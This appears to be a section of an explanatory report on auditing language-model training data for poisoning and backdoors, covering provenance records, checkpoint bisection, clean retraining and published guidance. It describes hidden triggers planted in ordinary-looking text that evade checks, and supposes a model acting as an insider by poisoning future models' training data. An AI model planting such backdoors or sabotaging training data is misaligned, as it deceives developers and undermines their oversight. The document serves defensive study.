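### Records, checkpoints and repeated tests

Choosing what to audit by a document's source can work better than choosing by the training phase that uses it. Material from the public dataset OpenThoughts3 was used in post-training one model and midtraining another, so inspecting the dataset once would have helped protect both. Developers can trace a suspicious source into every phase it reached if they have a provenance record, which shows where each document came from and who has changed it since.

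*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, describes how to keep such a record. The developer stores it in a cryptographically signed ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Whoever revises a dataset signs the revision. Like hashes, the record makes secret changes harder but cannot show that the original page was harmless.

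A log of the order in which a model saw its data is useful together with saved checkpoints. The K2-Horizon developers kept about 90 checkpoints from the pretraining of their largest model. If they learned the trigger of a hidden backdoor, they could repeatedly halve the range of checkpoints and find the first one that responds to the trigger in about seven tests. Training between that checkpoint and the previous one would cover about 20 million text sequences, compared with 1.8 billion in the whole run. However, most of the poison might lie earlier, since a simple backdoor may not appear until a model has seen about a hundred poisoned documents. The search would show when the backdoor became active but not which documents caused it.

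Ending training on trusted data may weaken a backdoor that the audit missed. Souly and colleagues suggest that continued clean training could eventually remove some backdoors. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* found further clean training quite effective, at least against attacks that transfer from one domain to another, although an earlier study had found it ineffective. Clean training also hides what remains of a backdoor, so a developer who relies on it should test the model both before and after.

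Behavioral tests and data inspection can each catch some poison that the other misses. Fendley and colleagues distinguish how well poison hides in the data from how well it hides in the trained model. Gibberish documents are easier to spot than the backdoor they create, while a slant toward one brand of kettle is easier to spot in the model than in the articles that caused it. The hardest case is a hidden trigger planted with ordinary-looking text, like the number lists in Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, because it can escape both checks.

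Since some backdoors emerge only after fine-tuning, a developer should ask the model the same questions after each training stage. Comparing the answers would show roughly when an unwanted slant appeared, and therefore which data to inspect first.

### What agencies and developers do

The NSA guidance calls for robust data security "at every phase" and does not rank the phases of training. It recommends that organizations check a dataset for malicious material before accepting it, and check again whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. It also advises buyers of datasets and models to consider requiring formal certification that the supplier knows of no compromised data. The guidance is mainly for organizations that use AI. Many of them will never see a pretraining corpus and have to rely on such assurances, which cover only the poisoning a supplier knows about.

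Developers disclose little about how they divide their efforts among training phases. *Deep Ignorance* noted in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much of it there was, or how they evaluated the filter. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a little more specific. Beam's developers removed duplicate and near-duplicate text, sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data, and plan to add detectors for individual harms. None of these filters targets planted associations.

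The alignment assessment in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a review of training data and an automated audit of the model's conduct. Anthropic still expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

A later Anthropic risk report, on its model Claude Mythos Preview, analyzes the danger, among others, that a model might act as another kind of insider by poisoning the training data of future models. A model that writes, filters or grades training data could have access to several phases at once, so it is the sort of attacker against which auditing all phases evenly matters most.

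The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, did not treat its human feedback platforms as a source of risk. After discovering that safeguards had been missing there, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely. The missing filters concerned misuse of the models, not poisoned data. But human feedback is also a source of post-training data, so the company had overlooked platforms that could supply data to one of the smallest and most influential phases of training.
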